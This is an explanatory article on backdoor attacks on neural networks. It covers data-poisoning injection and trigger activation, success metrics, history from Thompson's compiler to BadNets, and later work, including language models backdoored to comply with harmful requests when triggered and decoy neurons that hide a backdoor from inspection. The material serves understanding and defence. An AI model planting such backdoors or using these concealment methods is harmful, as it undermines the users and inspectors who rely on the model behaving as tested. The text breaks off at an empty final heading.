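# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: injection before deployment, triggering at use

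## What is a backdoor attack, and what happens in each of its two phases?

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network so that it works normally on almost every input but misbehaves when an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. In the first phase, before the network goes into use, the attacker plants a hidden rule in it, called the backdoor. In the second phase, once the network is in use, an input containing the trigger makes it produce the behaviour the attacker chose in advance. A common example is software that reads road signs for a car. It recognises stop signs correctly unless a certain sticker is on the sign, in which case it reports a speed limit. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of this kind in *BadNets*, and most later research on the subject starts from their work.

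"Backdoor", "trojan" and "trapdoor" are names for the same attack. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Backdoor Learning*, use "backdoor" because it is the most common term among researchers, but note that "trojan" and "neural trojan" are also common. The documentation of TrojAI, a software library for research on these attacks, uses "trojan" as the main term and lists "trapdoor" as a synonym.

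### The network and the test it has to pass

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. In a sign classifier, the input could be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output is one probability for each kind of sign. The network's answer is the kind with the highest probability. The network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, adds some constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on.

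The designer chooses the number and size of the layers. Training sets the weights, often millions of them. The training algorithm runs the network on many examples with known correct answers (labels), uses a loss function to measure how far the network's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Nobody can tell how the network will treat a given photograph just by reading the finished weights.

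Developers test a trained network on a validation set of labelled examples held back from training, and count how many it gets right. If the accuracy is high enough, they deploy the network and it starts to process new inputs, a stage called inference. An attacker has to insert a backdoor before that stage, usually during training, and the network must still pass the accuracy test.

### From the sticker to the wrong reading

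The attacker first chooses a trigger and a target behaviour. For the sign classifier, the trigger is the sticker and the target behaviour is answering "speed limit". In classification, such an answer is usually called the target label. Other systems allow other kinds of behaviour, such as the TrojAI documentation's example of a game-playing agent that boxes competently until the trigger appears and then tries to take punches.

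According to the same documentation, a trigger should be rare in normal operation, or the backdoor will activate during tests and everyday use and raise suspicion. The attacker should also be able to place the trigger, or at least know when it will appear on its own. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in a corner of the image that is always dark in ordinary examples, which ruled out accidental activation.

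The first phase is injection, and the method researchers have studied most is data poisoning. The attacker takes some training photographs, adds the sticker, gives them the target label and mixes them in with the rest. Training on this mixture teaches the network to read signs and also to give the target label when the sticker is present. *BadNets* illustrates these two tasks with two networks side by side, one that reads signs and one that looks only for the sticker, and a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has specified the architecture, so the poisoned training has to find weights that let a single network do both tasks. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists a method that doesn't rely on poisoned data, which is to change the weights of a finished model directly.

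The user then tests the model. In the version that Gu and colleagues formalise, the user has outsourced the training, does not fully trust the trainer, and accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker never sees that set and does not need to, because it contains ordinary photographs without the sticker, and on those the backdoored network gives the same answers as an honestly trained one. A larger validation set of the same kind does not help. Even if one photograph in 10,000 showed the sticker, the backdoor would lower accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which no user would notice. A test that reliably exposed the backdoor would have to include the trigger, which the user does not know.

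Triggering is the second phase. Someone puts the sticker on a real sign, the car's camera photographs it, and the network reports a speed limit. The network's weights haven't changed since it passed the test. If someone removes the sticker, the network reads the sign correctly again.

The attacker needs different access in each phase. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) assumes white-box access during injection (the attacker can see the model's internals and training) and only black-box access afterwards (the attacker can send inputs and see outputs). Injection can require less access than this. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker only publishes poisoned code where a developer is likely to collect it, and never accesses the developer's private data, computers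 or model.

Both of these papers divide the attack into two phases. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sequence of events in three steps, counting the making of poisoned examples as a separate step before injection and activation. This makes it clearer that the attacker makes the examples, while the victim unknowingly carries out the injection by downloading them and running the training. But the two-phase count fits more attacks, because an attacker who edits a model's weights directly has no poisoned examples to make.

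### The two aims as a formula

The attacker wants normal behaviour on clean inputs and the target behaviour on triggered ones. Write f for the network, x for an input and y for its correct label. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger, so that T(x) is the same photograph with the sticker on it, and let L be the loss. The attacker then wants weights for f that minimise this sum:

average of L(f(x), y) over clean pairs (x, y)  +  λ × average of L(f(T(x)), target) over triggered pairs (T(x), target)

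The first term is the one any honest trainer would minimise. The second is small when the network gives the target answer to triggered inputs. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

For an attacker who only poisons data, λ is not a free choice. Suppose the training set holds n clean examples and m poisoned ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n + m of them, and a line of algebra shows that this is the same as minimising the sum above with λ = m/n. Li, Jiang and colleagues give exactly this value for attacks in the style of *BadNets*. With 9,500 clean examples and 500 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 5%, λ comes to about 0.05. The attacker can raise it only by adding more poisoned examples, which also gives an inspector more to find. An attacker who runs the training can set λ to any value at all. (The formula in Li, Sun and colleagues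 gives the two averages equal weight. Plain training on pooled data would do that only if the clean and poisoned sets were the same size.)

The survey's own formula has a third term, which penalises poisoned examples that a person or a program could spot. Its weight is zero for *BadNets*, where the doctoring is visible in the images. This term concerns how well the injection is hidden, and a backdoor can work whatever the term's value.

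Gu and colleagues also count an attack with no particular target as a success if the network's answer to a triggered input differs from the one a cleanly trained network would give. Ye and colleagues make the two aims measurable by requiring that the backdoored model's loss on clean inputs be about the same as a cleanly trained model's, and that the probability of the target answer on triggered inputs reach a high threshold, for which they suggest 0.9.

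### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Each term of the formula has a matching measurement. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour.

The second measure needs some care in classification, because some test inputs belong to the target class already. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, therefore define it as a conditional probability:

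attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target, given that y ≠ target ]

An example shows why the target class should be left out when measuring an attack's success. Suppose a clean model, with no backdoor, is tested on 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and gets 95% of every class right. If the trigger is added to every image and the model ignores it, 950 of the 1,000 images in the target class still get the target label, because it is their correct one. The model gets 450 of the other 9,000 wrong, and if these mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 50 of them land on the target. In total, 1,000 of the 10,000 images get the target label, so the attack seems to succeed 10% of the time even though the model has no backdoor. With the target class left out, the count is 50 in 9,000, or about 0.6%, which is the rate at which the model's ordinary mistakes land on the target label.

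The distortion is worst for weak backdoors. If every image of the target class keeps its label, a true success rate of 5% would appear as 14.5%, and one of 80% as 82%. With only two classes of equal size, a clean model would appear to have a success rate of about 50%.

A language model writes text, so there may be no class to leave out, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as success. Makhlouf and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. They counted any triggered request that the model did not refuse as a success, and the success rate ranged from 85.7% to 95.2% across the four models they compared.

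An early paper, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), also reports the success rate with a wrong key, meaning a pattern other than the attacker's. Later work often omits this measurement. The attacker ideally wants the rate to be 0%. If any sticker could trigger the backdoor in the sign classifier, passers-by would trigger it by accident, and people would soon discover it.

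Published backdoor attacks usually have a high attack success rate, but an attack does not need one to count as a backdoor. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) points out that the emphasis on high rates has also shaped the design and testing of defences. A low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts give about an 89% chance of at least one success.

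### Neighbouring attacks

Other attacks also make a model give wrong answers, and some use poisoned data too. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, sorts poisoning attacks by what they damage and when the attacker has to act. The table adds adversarial examples, which involve no poisoning.

| Attack | Before the model is in use, the attacker changes | When the model is in use, the attacker changes | Inputs that go wrong | Does a test on clean data reveal it? |
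|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attack | the training data or the model | the input, by adding the trigger | any input with the trigger | rarely |
| Adversarial example | nothing | the input, by a computed alteration | the altered inputs | no |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | the training data | nothing | ordinary inputs in general | usually |
| Targeted poisoning | the training data | nothing | particular inputs chosen in advance | rarely |

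An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. The attacker has to search for a weakness the network already has, often by sending it many trial inputs. Recent methods that use only the model's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000, according to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025). A backdoor attacker doesn't need to search at this stage, because they chose the trigger pattern before training.

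Backdoor attacks and adversarial examples are hardest to tell apart when a single adversarial alteration works on many different images, since it then behaves much like a trigger. But a backdoor attacker can choose the pattern, while an adversarial attacker must use whatever pattern a search finds. Gu and colleagues observe that this freedom could make a backdoor sticker on a stop sign less noticeable than one designed to fool a network without a backdoor. They also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were solved, because networks are meant to pick out particular features of an input and treat them specially. In some support of this, Li, Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which training a network to resist adversarial examples may have made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

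Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the model perform badly in general. A sign classifier poisoned this way would often misread stop signs, with or without stickers. The damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. Cinà and colleagues consider the attack unworkable for a dishonest trainer, because the user would test the model and reject it. They mention one exception, an attack that slows the model down without changing its accuracy.

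Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared this kind of poisoning with backdoors. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 small images (handwritten digits in some runs, clothing in others) and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of them. They either gave the poisoned images random wrong labels or added a small trigger to them and gave them all the same target label.

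At 20%, wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a standard method, from 90.1% to 83.0% on the digits. With the backdoor, its accuracy was 89.8%, and the attack succeeded on 98.8% of images from outside the target class. Across all the backdoored models, the success rate was between 96.7% and 100%. But wrong labels hardly affected a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, and one backdoored model lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy, which an alert user might notice. None of these classifiers was a neural network, so backdoors are not limited to neural networks.

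Targeted poisoning comes closest to a backdoor attack. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model fails on particular inputs, such as photographs of one stop sign at one junction, and works normally on everything else. The model passes validation for much the same reason a backdoored model does. But because there is no trigger, the attacker has to decide at the start which inputs will fail and cannot extend the effect to a new sign later by adding a sticker to it. The word "targeted" can be confusing here, because *BadNets* uses "targeted attack" to mean a backdoor attack meant to produce a specific wrong answer.

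Targeted poisoning and backdoor attacks can overlap. NIST describes a form of targeted poisoning that affects a whole subpopulation, meaning all inputs that share certain features. TrojAI allows a trigger to be something that exists naturally in the world, provided the attacker knows when it will be present. If a subpopulation shares one visible feature and a backdoor uses that same feature as its trigger, the two attacks would be difficult to tell apart from the model's behaviour alone.

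## Which earlier research did the two-phase model grow out of?

Cinà and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and the first backdoor attacks by poisoning to 2017. Most of the parts of a backdoor attack are older than 2017, but researchers had worked on them separately. Learning theorists and security researchers had found that a small share of bad training examples can spoil a model. Programmers and chip designers knew that a product can hide a function that ordinary tests never trigger. Geigel (2013) hid a computer program inside a neural network, but that attack did not work by changing the network's predictions.

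### How much bad data a learner can tolerate

The theory predates the attacks by about twenty years. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked how well an algorithm can learn when an adversary corrupts some of its training examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved limits that hold for any algorithm. In their model, the algorithm requests examples one at a time. With a fixed probability β (beta), an adversary supplies the example and can choose anything; otherwise, the algorithm receives an uncorrupted example. The adversary knows the correct rule, has unlimited computing power and can see the algorithm's internal state.

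If the learned rule must have an error rate below ε (epsilon), then β, the fraction of bad examples, has to be smaller than ε/(1 + ε), no matter how much data or computing power is available. For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1, so fewer than one example in eleven can be bad.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the algorithm. Suppose it is learning to tell warning signs from other signs and has 1,100 examples labeled "warning", made up of 900 red triangles, 100 yellow diamonds and 100 blue circles. Either the diamonds are warning signs and the adversary added the circles, or the reverse. The examples labeled "other" don't show which is true, because they consist of 900 white squares, 100 diamonds and 100 circles. Whatever the algorithm decides, in at least one of the two situations it gets 100 of the 1,000 honest examples of a class wrong, an error rate of 10%. The adversary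 supplied 100 of every 1,100 examples, which is the one in eleven from the formula.

Random label errors do much less harm than an adversary's changes. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, at any fixed rate below one half. When an adversary corrupts the data, no algorithm can get its error rate much below the share of bad examples.

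Kearns and Li were thinking more of careless teachers and faulty transmission equipment than of attackers. They used an adversary to avoid making assumptions about the errors. They also judged a learned rule by its error on the examples that normally occur, and pointed out that a rule can therefore ignore examples that hardly ever appear in training. A photograph of a stop sign with an attacker's sticker on it is one such example.

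The same gap appears in their more encouraging results. If β is less than ε/4 and there are enough examples, a rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible examples will have an error rate below ε. If 1% of the examples are bad, the error rate will be at most slightly above 4%. A backdoored sign classifier could meet that guarantee and still misread every stop sign with the sticker.

### Attacks on spam filters and worm detectors

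Gu and colleagues trace attacks on machine learning back to spam filters, where an attacker either worded messages so that they slipped through or corrupted the training data so that the filter blocked legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied the corruption of training data in SpamBayes, an open-source filter. In their attack, the attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the user marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless.

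Other researchers attacked systems that learn to recognise worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. Two such systems, Polygraph and Autograph, looked for byte strings typical of worm traffic and used them as signatures to block later traffic. Newsome and colleagues poisoned Polygraph's training so that it missed malicious traffic and raised false alarms. Chung and Mok got Autograph to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic. They called this an allergy attack because the system then reacts against something harmless.

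An allergy attack is a little like a backdoor, because the attacker picks a pattern and the system learns a fixed response to it. But the pattern already occurs in ordinary traffic, so the damage starts without any further action by the attacker, and the people whose traffic is blocked are likely to complain.

Barreno and colleagues sorted the attacks of this period into causative attacks, which manipulate the training data, and exploratory attacks, which exploit the finished classifier without changing its training. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses the same division. A backdoor attack needs both kinds of action, because the injection is causative and the triggering relies on a specially prepared input, as exploratory attacks do.

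At least one early attack already had two steps. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learns what normal traffic on a large network looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. Their attacker first adds irregular traffic during training, so that the detector accepts a wider range as normal, and later launches an attack that the detector would otherwise have caught. These steps resemble injection and triggering, but the attack uses no secret pattern. The detector becomes less sensitive to a whole kind of traffic, whoever sends it.

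### Calculating the most damaging example

Cinà and colleagues describe the early attacks as rules of thumb, each designed for a particular application, with no common mathematics. That changed in 2012. The attack by Biggio and colleagues that year was on support vector machines, a type of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary and keeps the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples as wide as it can. The attacker adds one point x with a fixed wrong label y to the training data, and wants to know where to put it to do the most harm:

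choose x to maximise the total loss of f_x on a set of validation examples,

where f_x is the support vector machine trained on the original data plus (x, y)

The loss of a validation example is zero if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and grows as it moves towards the boundary and past it. The problem has two levels because the attacker can't judge a position for x without knowing how training would turn out. The inner level is the victim's training, which minimises the loss on the training data, and the outer level is the attacker's choice of x, which maximises the loss on the validation data.

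Trying every position would take far too long, so Biggio and colleagues used the fact that the boundary usually shifts smoothly when one training point moves slightly. The attacker copies an honest example, flips its label and trains the classifier with it. The attacker then calculates which direction of movement would raise the validation loss fastest, moves the point a short way in that direction and trains again. These steps repeat until the loss hardly increases. This finds a good position, though not always the best one.

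Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. A single attack image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. In one run, the image began as a 7 labeled 1, and its lower stroke gradually straightened until it looked more like a 1. Flipping the label without altering the image did less damage. The attack image made up about 1% of the training data, and the attacker knew all of that data. Biggio and colleagues admit that such knowledge is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

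(Cinà and colleagues credit the first two-level formulation to a different paper of 2012, on choosing which labels to flip. The attack by Biggio and colleagues has the same structure.)

This attacker wants the classifier to fail on ordinary inputs. A later account of the attack, in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), explicitly states the assumption that the attacker does not manipulate the test data. Cinà and colleagues have since written backdoor attacks in the same two-level form, with two changes. The attacker now wants the loss on ordinary inputs to stay low, and the formula includes a trigger, which is an alteration to the input at the time of use. In the attack on support vector machines, this alteration is zero.

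### Poisoning a neural network towards a chosen answer

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) observed in *Neural Trojans* that poisoning attacks on neural networks had received less attention than attacks on simpler models. One exception, *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016), is the work Gu and colleagues considered closest to their own. Its attacks poison networks that many users train together without sharing their data. Each user trains a copy of the network on their own examples and sends the changes to a central server, with random noise added for privacy. The server combines the changes into one network. A malicious user can corrupt only their own examples and can't see anyone else's.

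In the experiment on handwritten digits, 30 users had 2,000 images each. The malicious users wanted the shared network to read one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 3. Each kept only their images of the first digit, copied these until they had 2,000 again, and labelled them all as the second digit. Shen and colleagues ran this for every pair of digits. They also tried two pairs of German traffic signs, including one where the aim was to make the network read a bicycle crossing as a wild-animal crossing.

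| Share of malicious users | Digits: average success rate | Digits: average loss of accuracy | Bicycle sign: success rate | Bicycle sign: loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 9 points | 31% | 2 points |
| 20% | 91% | 16 points | 18% | 3 points |
| 30% | 96% | 24 points | 79% | 9 points |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of 99% when the attacker poisons 10% of the data. Gu and colleagues repeat that figure, but it is the best case. With 10% malicious users, the network read 94% of 0s as 6s but only 3% of 4s as 0s, and the average success rate was 65%. The signs were even harder to attack, and the dip in success at 20% suggests that results from only two pairs are weak evidence.

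Shen and colleagues (2016) reported the two measurements that later became standard for backdoors. One is the attack success rate, the share of inputs from the chosen class that receive the attacker's label, and the other is the loss of overall accuracy. But their attack has no trigger, so any ordinary image of the chosen digit can be misclassified. Cinà and colleagues date the first targeted poisoning attacks to 2017. That is consistent with the 2016 paper only if "targeted" means aimed at particular inputs, since Shen and colleagues aimed at a whole class.

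Gu and colleagues argue that a user would probably detect this attack by testing the network on a validation set. They are right about the digits, because the network's accuracy was 86% without the attack, and misreading every 1 as a 3 gets about a tenth of the test images wrong. The argument is weaker for the traffic signs, which come in 43 classes. If these were equally common, misreading every example of one class would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points, which a user who looked only at the overall figure might attribute to chance. The user would have to check the accuracy for each sign separately, which would reveal the attack because, unlike a backdoor, it affects the ordinary bicycle signs in the validation set.

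### Hidden functions in software and chips

Writers on software security had described secret triggers much earlier. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known example in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It concerns a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs.

Thompson described a compiler with two additions. When the compiler translates the login program, the first addition inserts code that accepts an extra password known to the attacker. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the second addition hides the first. When the compiler translates a new version of itself, the second addition inserts both additions into the result. The attacker compiles the altered source code once, installs the resulting compiler and then deletes the additions from the source. The source code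 of both the compiler and the login program is then clean, but every compiler that users build from that source with the installed compiler still contains the backdoor.

This attack has both phases. The attacker injects the backdoor through the compiler, and later someone triggers it by typing the secret password. The login program handles all other passwords correctly, so a tester who doesn't know the secret has almost no chance of finding the fault. Inspecting the source code doesn't reveal the backdoor either, just as inspecting the training program doesn't reveal that a network was poisoned.

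Thompson's attacker, however, has to write the hidden function as explicit instructions, which an expert could in principle find and read in the machine code. Poisoning the training data stores the backdoor in the network's weights, which contain no comparable instructions for an expert to read.

Thompson pointed out that an attacker could hide the same trick at a lower level, even in the microcode inside a processor. Chip security researchers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. The circuit works correctly until a rare condition occurs and then malfunctions. Testing rarely finds a trojan because there are too many possible inputs to check. If a circuit takes a 64-bit number as input and a single value sets off the trojan, trying all of the about 18 billion billion values would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

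Liu and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. They considered a company that buys a trained network as a finished component, as chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks. In both cases, a compromised component works correctly on the vast majority of inputs but behaves very differently from a clean one on rare inputs. They also described two differences that make the defender's job harder. A circuit should never make a mistake, so one wrong output is a reason for suspicion, but even a clean neural network is sometimes wrong. And someone who buys a trained network usually can't train one independently, so they have no trusted copy for comparison.

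Hardware trojans also sit in a physical circuit. Liu and colleagues note that if an attacker altered the hardware that runs a network, existing methods of detecting hardware trojans would apply. They were interested in networks whose malicious function is in the weights. An unaltered chip would run such a network without any sign of tampering.

### A program hidden in a network's weights

Four years before these comparisons, Geigel built what he called a neural network trojan. He trained a network on a compromised dataset so that its weights held both what it needed for its normal task and the code of a malicious program (the payload). A specific input made the network release the payload. Geigel tried this with artificial payloads and with an existing piece of binary code. He built one version from an ordinary network and another with extra connections for handling sequences, for use in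 different circumstances.

Geigel's attack resembles a backdoor attack in its use of poisoned data and a secret input, but it differs in what happens to the network's output. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network outputs a sequence, which is then decoded into attack code and stored in the computer's memory. A network can't do this decoding by itself, so the attack also needs modified code around the network that treats the output as a program instead of an answer.

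Geigel's method, applied to the sign classifier, would make the network output a series of numbers in response to the sticker. The car's altered software would turn these numbers into instructions and run them. The instructions could do anything a program on that computer can do, such as deleting files. With the backdoor from *BadNets*, the network responds to the sticker with "speed limit". The car's software is unaltered and handles this like any other reading, so the harm comes from a wrong prediction and is limited to what the car does in response to a sign.

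If the car's owner replaced the altered software with a clean copy, Geigel's attack would stop working, because nothing would run the payload left in the weights. The *BadNets* backdoor requires only the network, so it would still work. But Geigel's attacker isn't limited to the network's own task, and can use a sign classifier to do damage unrelated to signs.

Jin and colleagues put Geigel's attack in the same category as *BadNets* because both use poisoned data, but they consider it not very general because the network has to be part of a program. This limitation matters more than the shared category, because an attacker who can already change the program around the network has other ways to run malicious code and uses the weights mainly to hide it. Geigel seems to have recognized the limitation. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Unsupervised Learning Trojan* (2014), he describes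 the new attack as more challenging than the earlier one because "the attacker does not control most of the environment".

Dating backdoor attacks from 2017 therefore makes sense, even though Geigel combined poisoned data with a trigger in 2013. The table compares the earlier work with the attack that followed.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Is there a trigger? | Does normal performance survive? |
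|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | a share of the training examples | no | no, errors rise with the share of bad examples |
| Attacks on spam filters and worm signatures | some of the messages or traffic used for training | no | usually not |
| Biggio and colleagues | one or more training examples | no | no, the aim is to lower it |
| Shen and colleagues | the data of some users | no, ordinary inputs of one class go wrong | partly |
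| Thompson's compiler | the compiler | yes, a secret password | yes |
| Hardware trojans | the design or manufacture of a circuit | yes, a rare input or condition | yes |
| Geigel | the training data and the code around the network | yes, a specific input | yes, by design |
| Backdoor attack on a neural network | the training data or the model | yes, a pattern the attacker chose | yes |

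## What did the BadNets paper show in 2017?

Gu and colleagues at New York University published *BadNets* in August 2017. A longer journal version followed in 2019, with Kang Liu as a fourth author.

The BadNets paper noted that training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, so many people rented computing power or paid someone else to do it. Two days before the 2017 submission deadline of NIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that such services were popular, at least among researchers.

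### Two ways to receive a backdoored network

In the outsourced-training attack, the trainer returns a set of weights, and the user accepts them only if the validation accuracy is at least a*. This threshold can come from the user's knowledge of the task, a contract with the trainer, or the accuracy of a simpler model trained in-house. In each case, the user doesn't know exactly how accurate an honestly trained network would have been. If the user sets a* to a simpler model's accuracy of 85%, and honest training would reach 90%, a backdoored network can be five points less accurate than an honest one and still pass.

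The trainer may add examples with any labels, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or even set weights by hand. But the user would easily notice a change to the architecture, so a backdoored network differs from a clean one only in the values of its weights.

In the pre-trained-model attack, the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it to a related task, which is called transfer learning. The user typically keeps the early layers, which detect general features such as edges and shapes, and retrains the last few on new data. For the attack to succeed, the adapted network must be accurate on the new task and must treat triggered inputs differently from a network adapted in the same way from a clean original. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues add that the published network must also do well on its original task, since the user can test it before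 adapting it. They consider this attack harder than the outsourced one because the attacker doesn't control the retraining.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The honest network read 99.5% of the test digits correctly. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. (A neuron is a unit that computes one of a layer's output numbers.)

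Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. To poison the training data, they copied a random share of the images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels, and put them in the training set alongside the originals.

In the single-target attack, the trigger turns one particular digit into another, such as a 1 into a 5. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The worst case was turning 1s into 5s, where 0.09% corresponds to a single image, since the MNIST test set contains 1,135 images of a 1.

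The all-to-all attack changes each triggered digit's label to the next one up, so a 3 becomes a 4. This is harder to learn than a single fixed label because the network must still recognize the digit. The backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images. It misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. These rates are so close that ordinary misreadings, rather than missed triggers, could account for most of the failures on triggered images.

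Gu and colleagues also compared poisoning rates of 10%, 33% and 50%. Adding a triggered copy of every training image gives a rate of 50%, and adding a copy of every second image gives 33%. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but the network slightly less accurate on clean digits. The attack already worked at 10%, the lowest rate they reported, and later researchers succeeded with far lower rates.

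### Traffic signs and a Post-it note

Traffic signs were a more realistic test because the system has to find the sign in a photograph taken from a car before classifying it. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an object detector whose three parts extract features from the image, propose regions that may contain an object, and classify each region. Their dataset had 8,612 American images, with the signs sorted into three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings.

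The BadNets paper used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and one of a flower. The researchers pasted these digitally onto the signs in the training images, scaling them to the size of the sign but not tilting them to match its angle. For each trigger, they trained one network to read stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs, and another to give any sign with the trigger a random wrong label. The table shows the results for stop signs.

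| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs, and overall clean accuracy fell by at most 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell more, by 3.6 to 12 points. A user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious if they had a good idea of how accurate a network without a backdoor would be. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg mention in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) that another group had proposed detecting backdoors by looking for a loss of accuracy in the target class.

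Gu and colleagues report the random-label attack only for the yellow square. The backdoored network correctly classified just 1.3% of signs with the square and 86.4% of signs without it. A network trained without the backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the square and 90.0% without it, so the square lowers accuracy somewhat just by covering part of the sign.

Gu and colleagues give no poisoning rate for the signs. When Liu and colleagues repeated the random-label attack, they added a triggered copy of every training image, so half of the enlarged training set was poisoned. So it is unclear whether poisoning 10% would have been enough for the signs, as it was for the digits.

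To test the backdoor on a real object, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The trigger had only been pasted digitally into images during training, but it also worked as a physical note. A single photograph isn't enough to show how reliably this happens.

Later evidence on physical triggers is mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) applied the *BadNets* method to face recognition, using photographs of ten volunteers wearing each of seven real objects. With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the objects triggered the backdoor at least 98% of the time in one standard network. The seventh, a pair of earrings, triggered it 69% of the time, because the network gave less weight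 to the edges of the face.

Traffic signs have proved more difficult. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports that *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that digitally pasted triggers carry over poorly to real signs. Doan and colleagues got better results by training with photographs of physical triggers, and made a detector report real give-way signs as 110 km/h speed limits.

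An object detector can also report two labels for the same object. When Dunnett and colleagues tested an earlier attack on Faster R-CNN with everyday objects, the detector gave the target label to 99.5% of triggered objects, but it also detected 44.7% of them under their correct label. A car whose detector reports both a speed limit and a stop sign might well stop. Gu and colleagues' success rates for stop signs don't show how often the detector reported both labels.

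### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the networks. They found first-layer filters in the digit networks that appeared to detect only the trigger, but found none in the sign networks. They suggest this is probably because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may need several layers to detect the trigger.

In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues compared each neuron's average output on clean images with its average output on images containing the trigger. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger made no difference to the rest. This gave them the idea of defending a network by looking for parts that never become active during validation and inspecting what they do.

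Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in backdoored face and speech networks, but showed that an attacker can build a backdoor without them. They removed the neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs, trained the smaller network on poisoned data, and then put the removed neurons back as decoys. In the resulting networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. The attack worked about as well as before on faces and speech, and its success rate on signs fell only from 99% to 90%. Such a backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds, even if clean inputs also activate that neuron.

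The networks that Gu and colleagues trained did have neurons dedicated to the backdoor, but a defender can't count on finding them. The attacker in *BadNets* had no reason to hide the backdoor from someone inspecting neurons, because the user in the threat model only measures accuracy. Researchers have since associated backdoors with many other parts of a model. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists embeddings (the numerical form in which a language model represents its input) and attention blocks among them.

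### From American signs to Swedish ones

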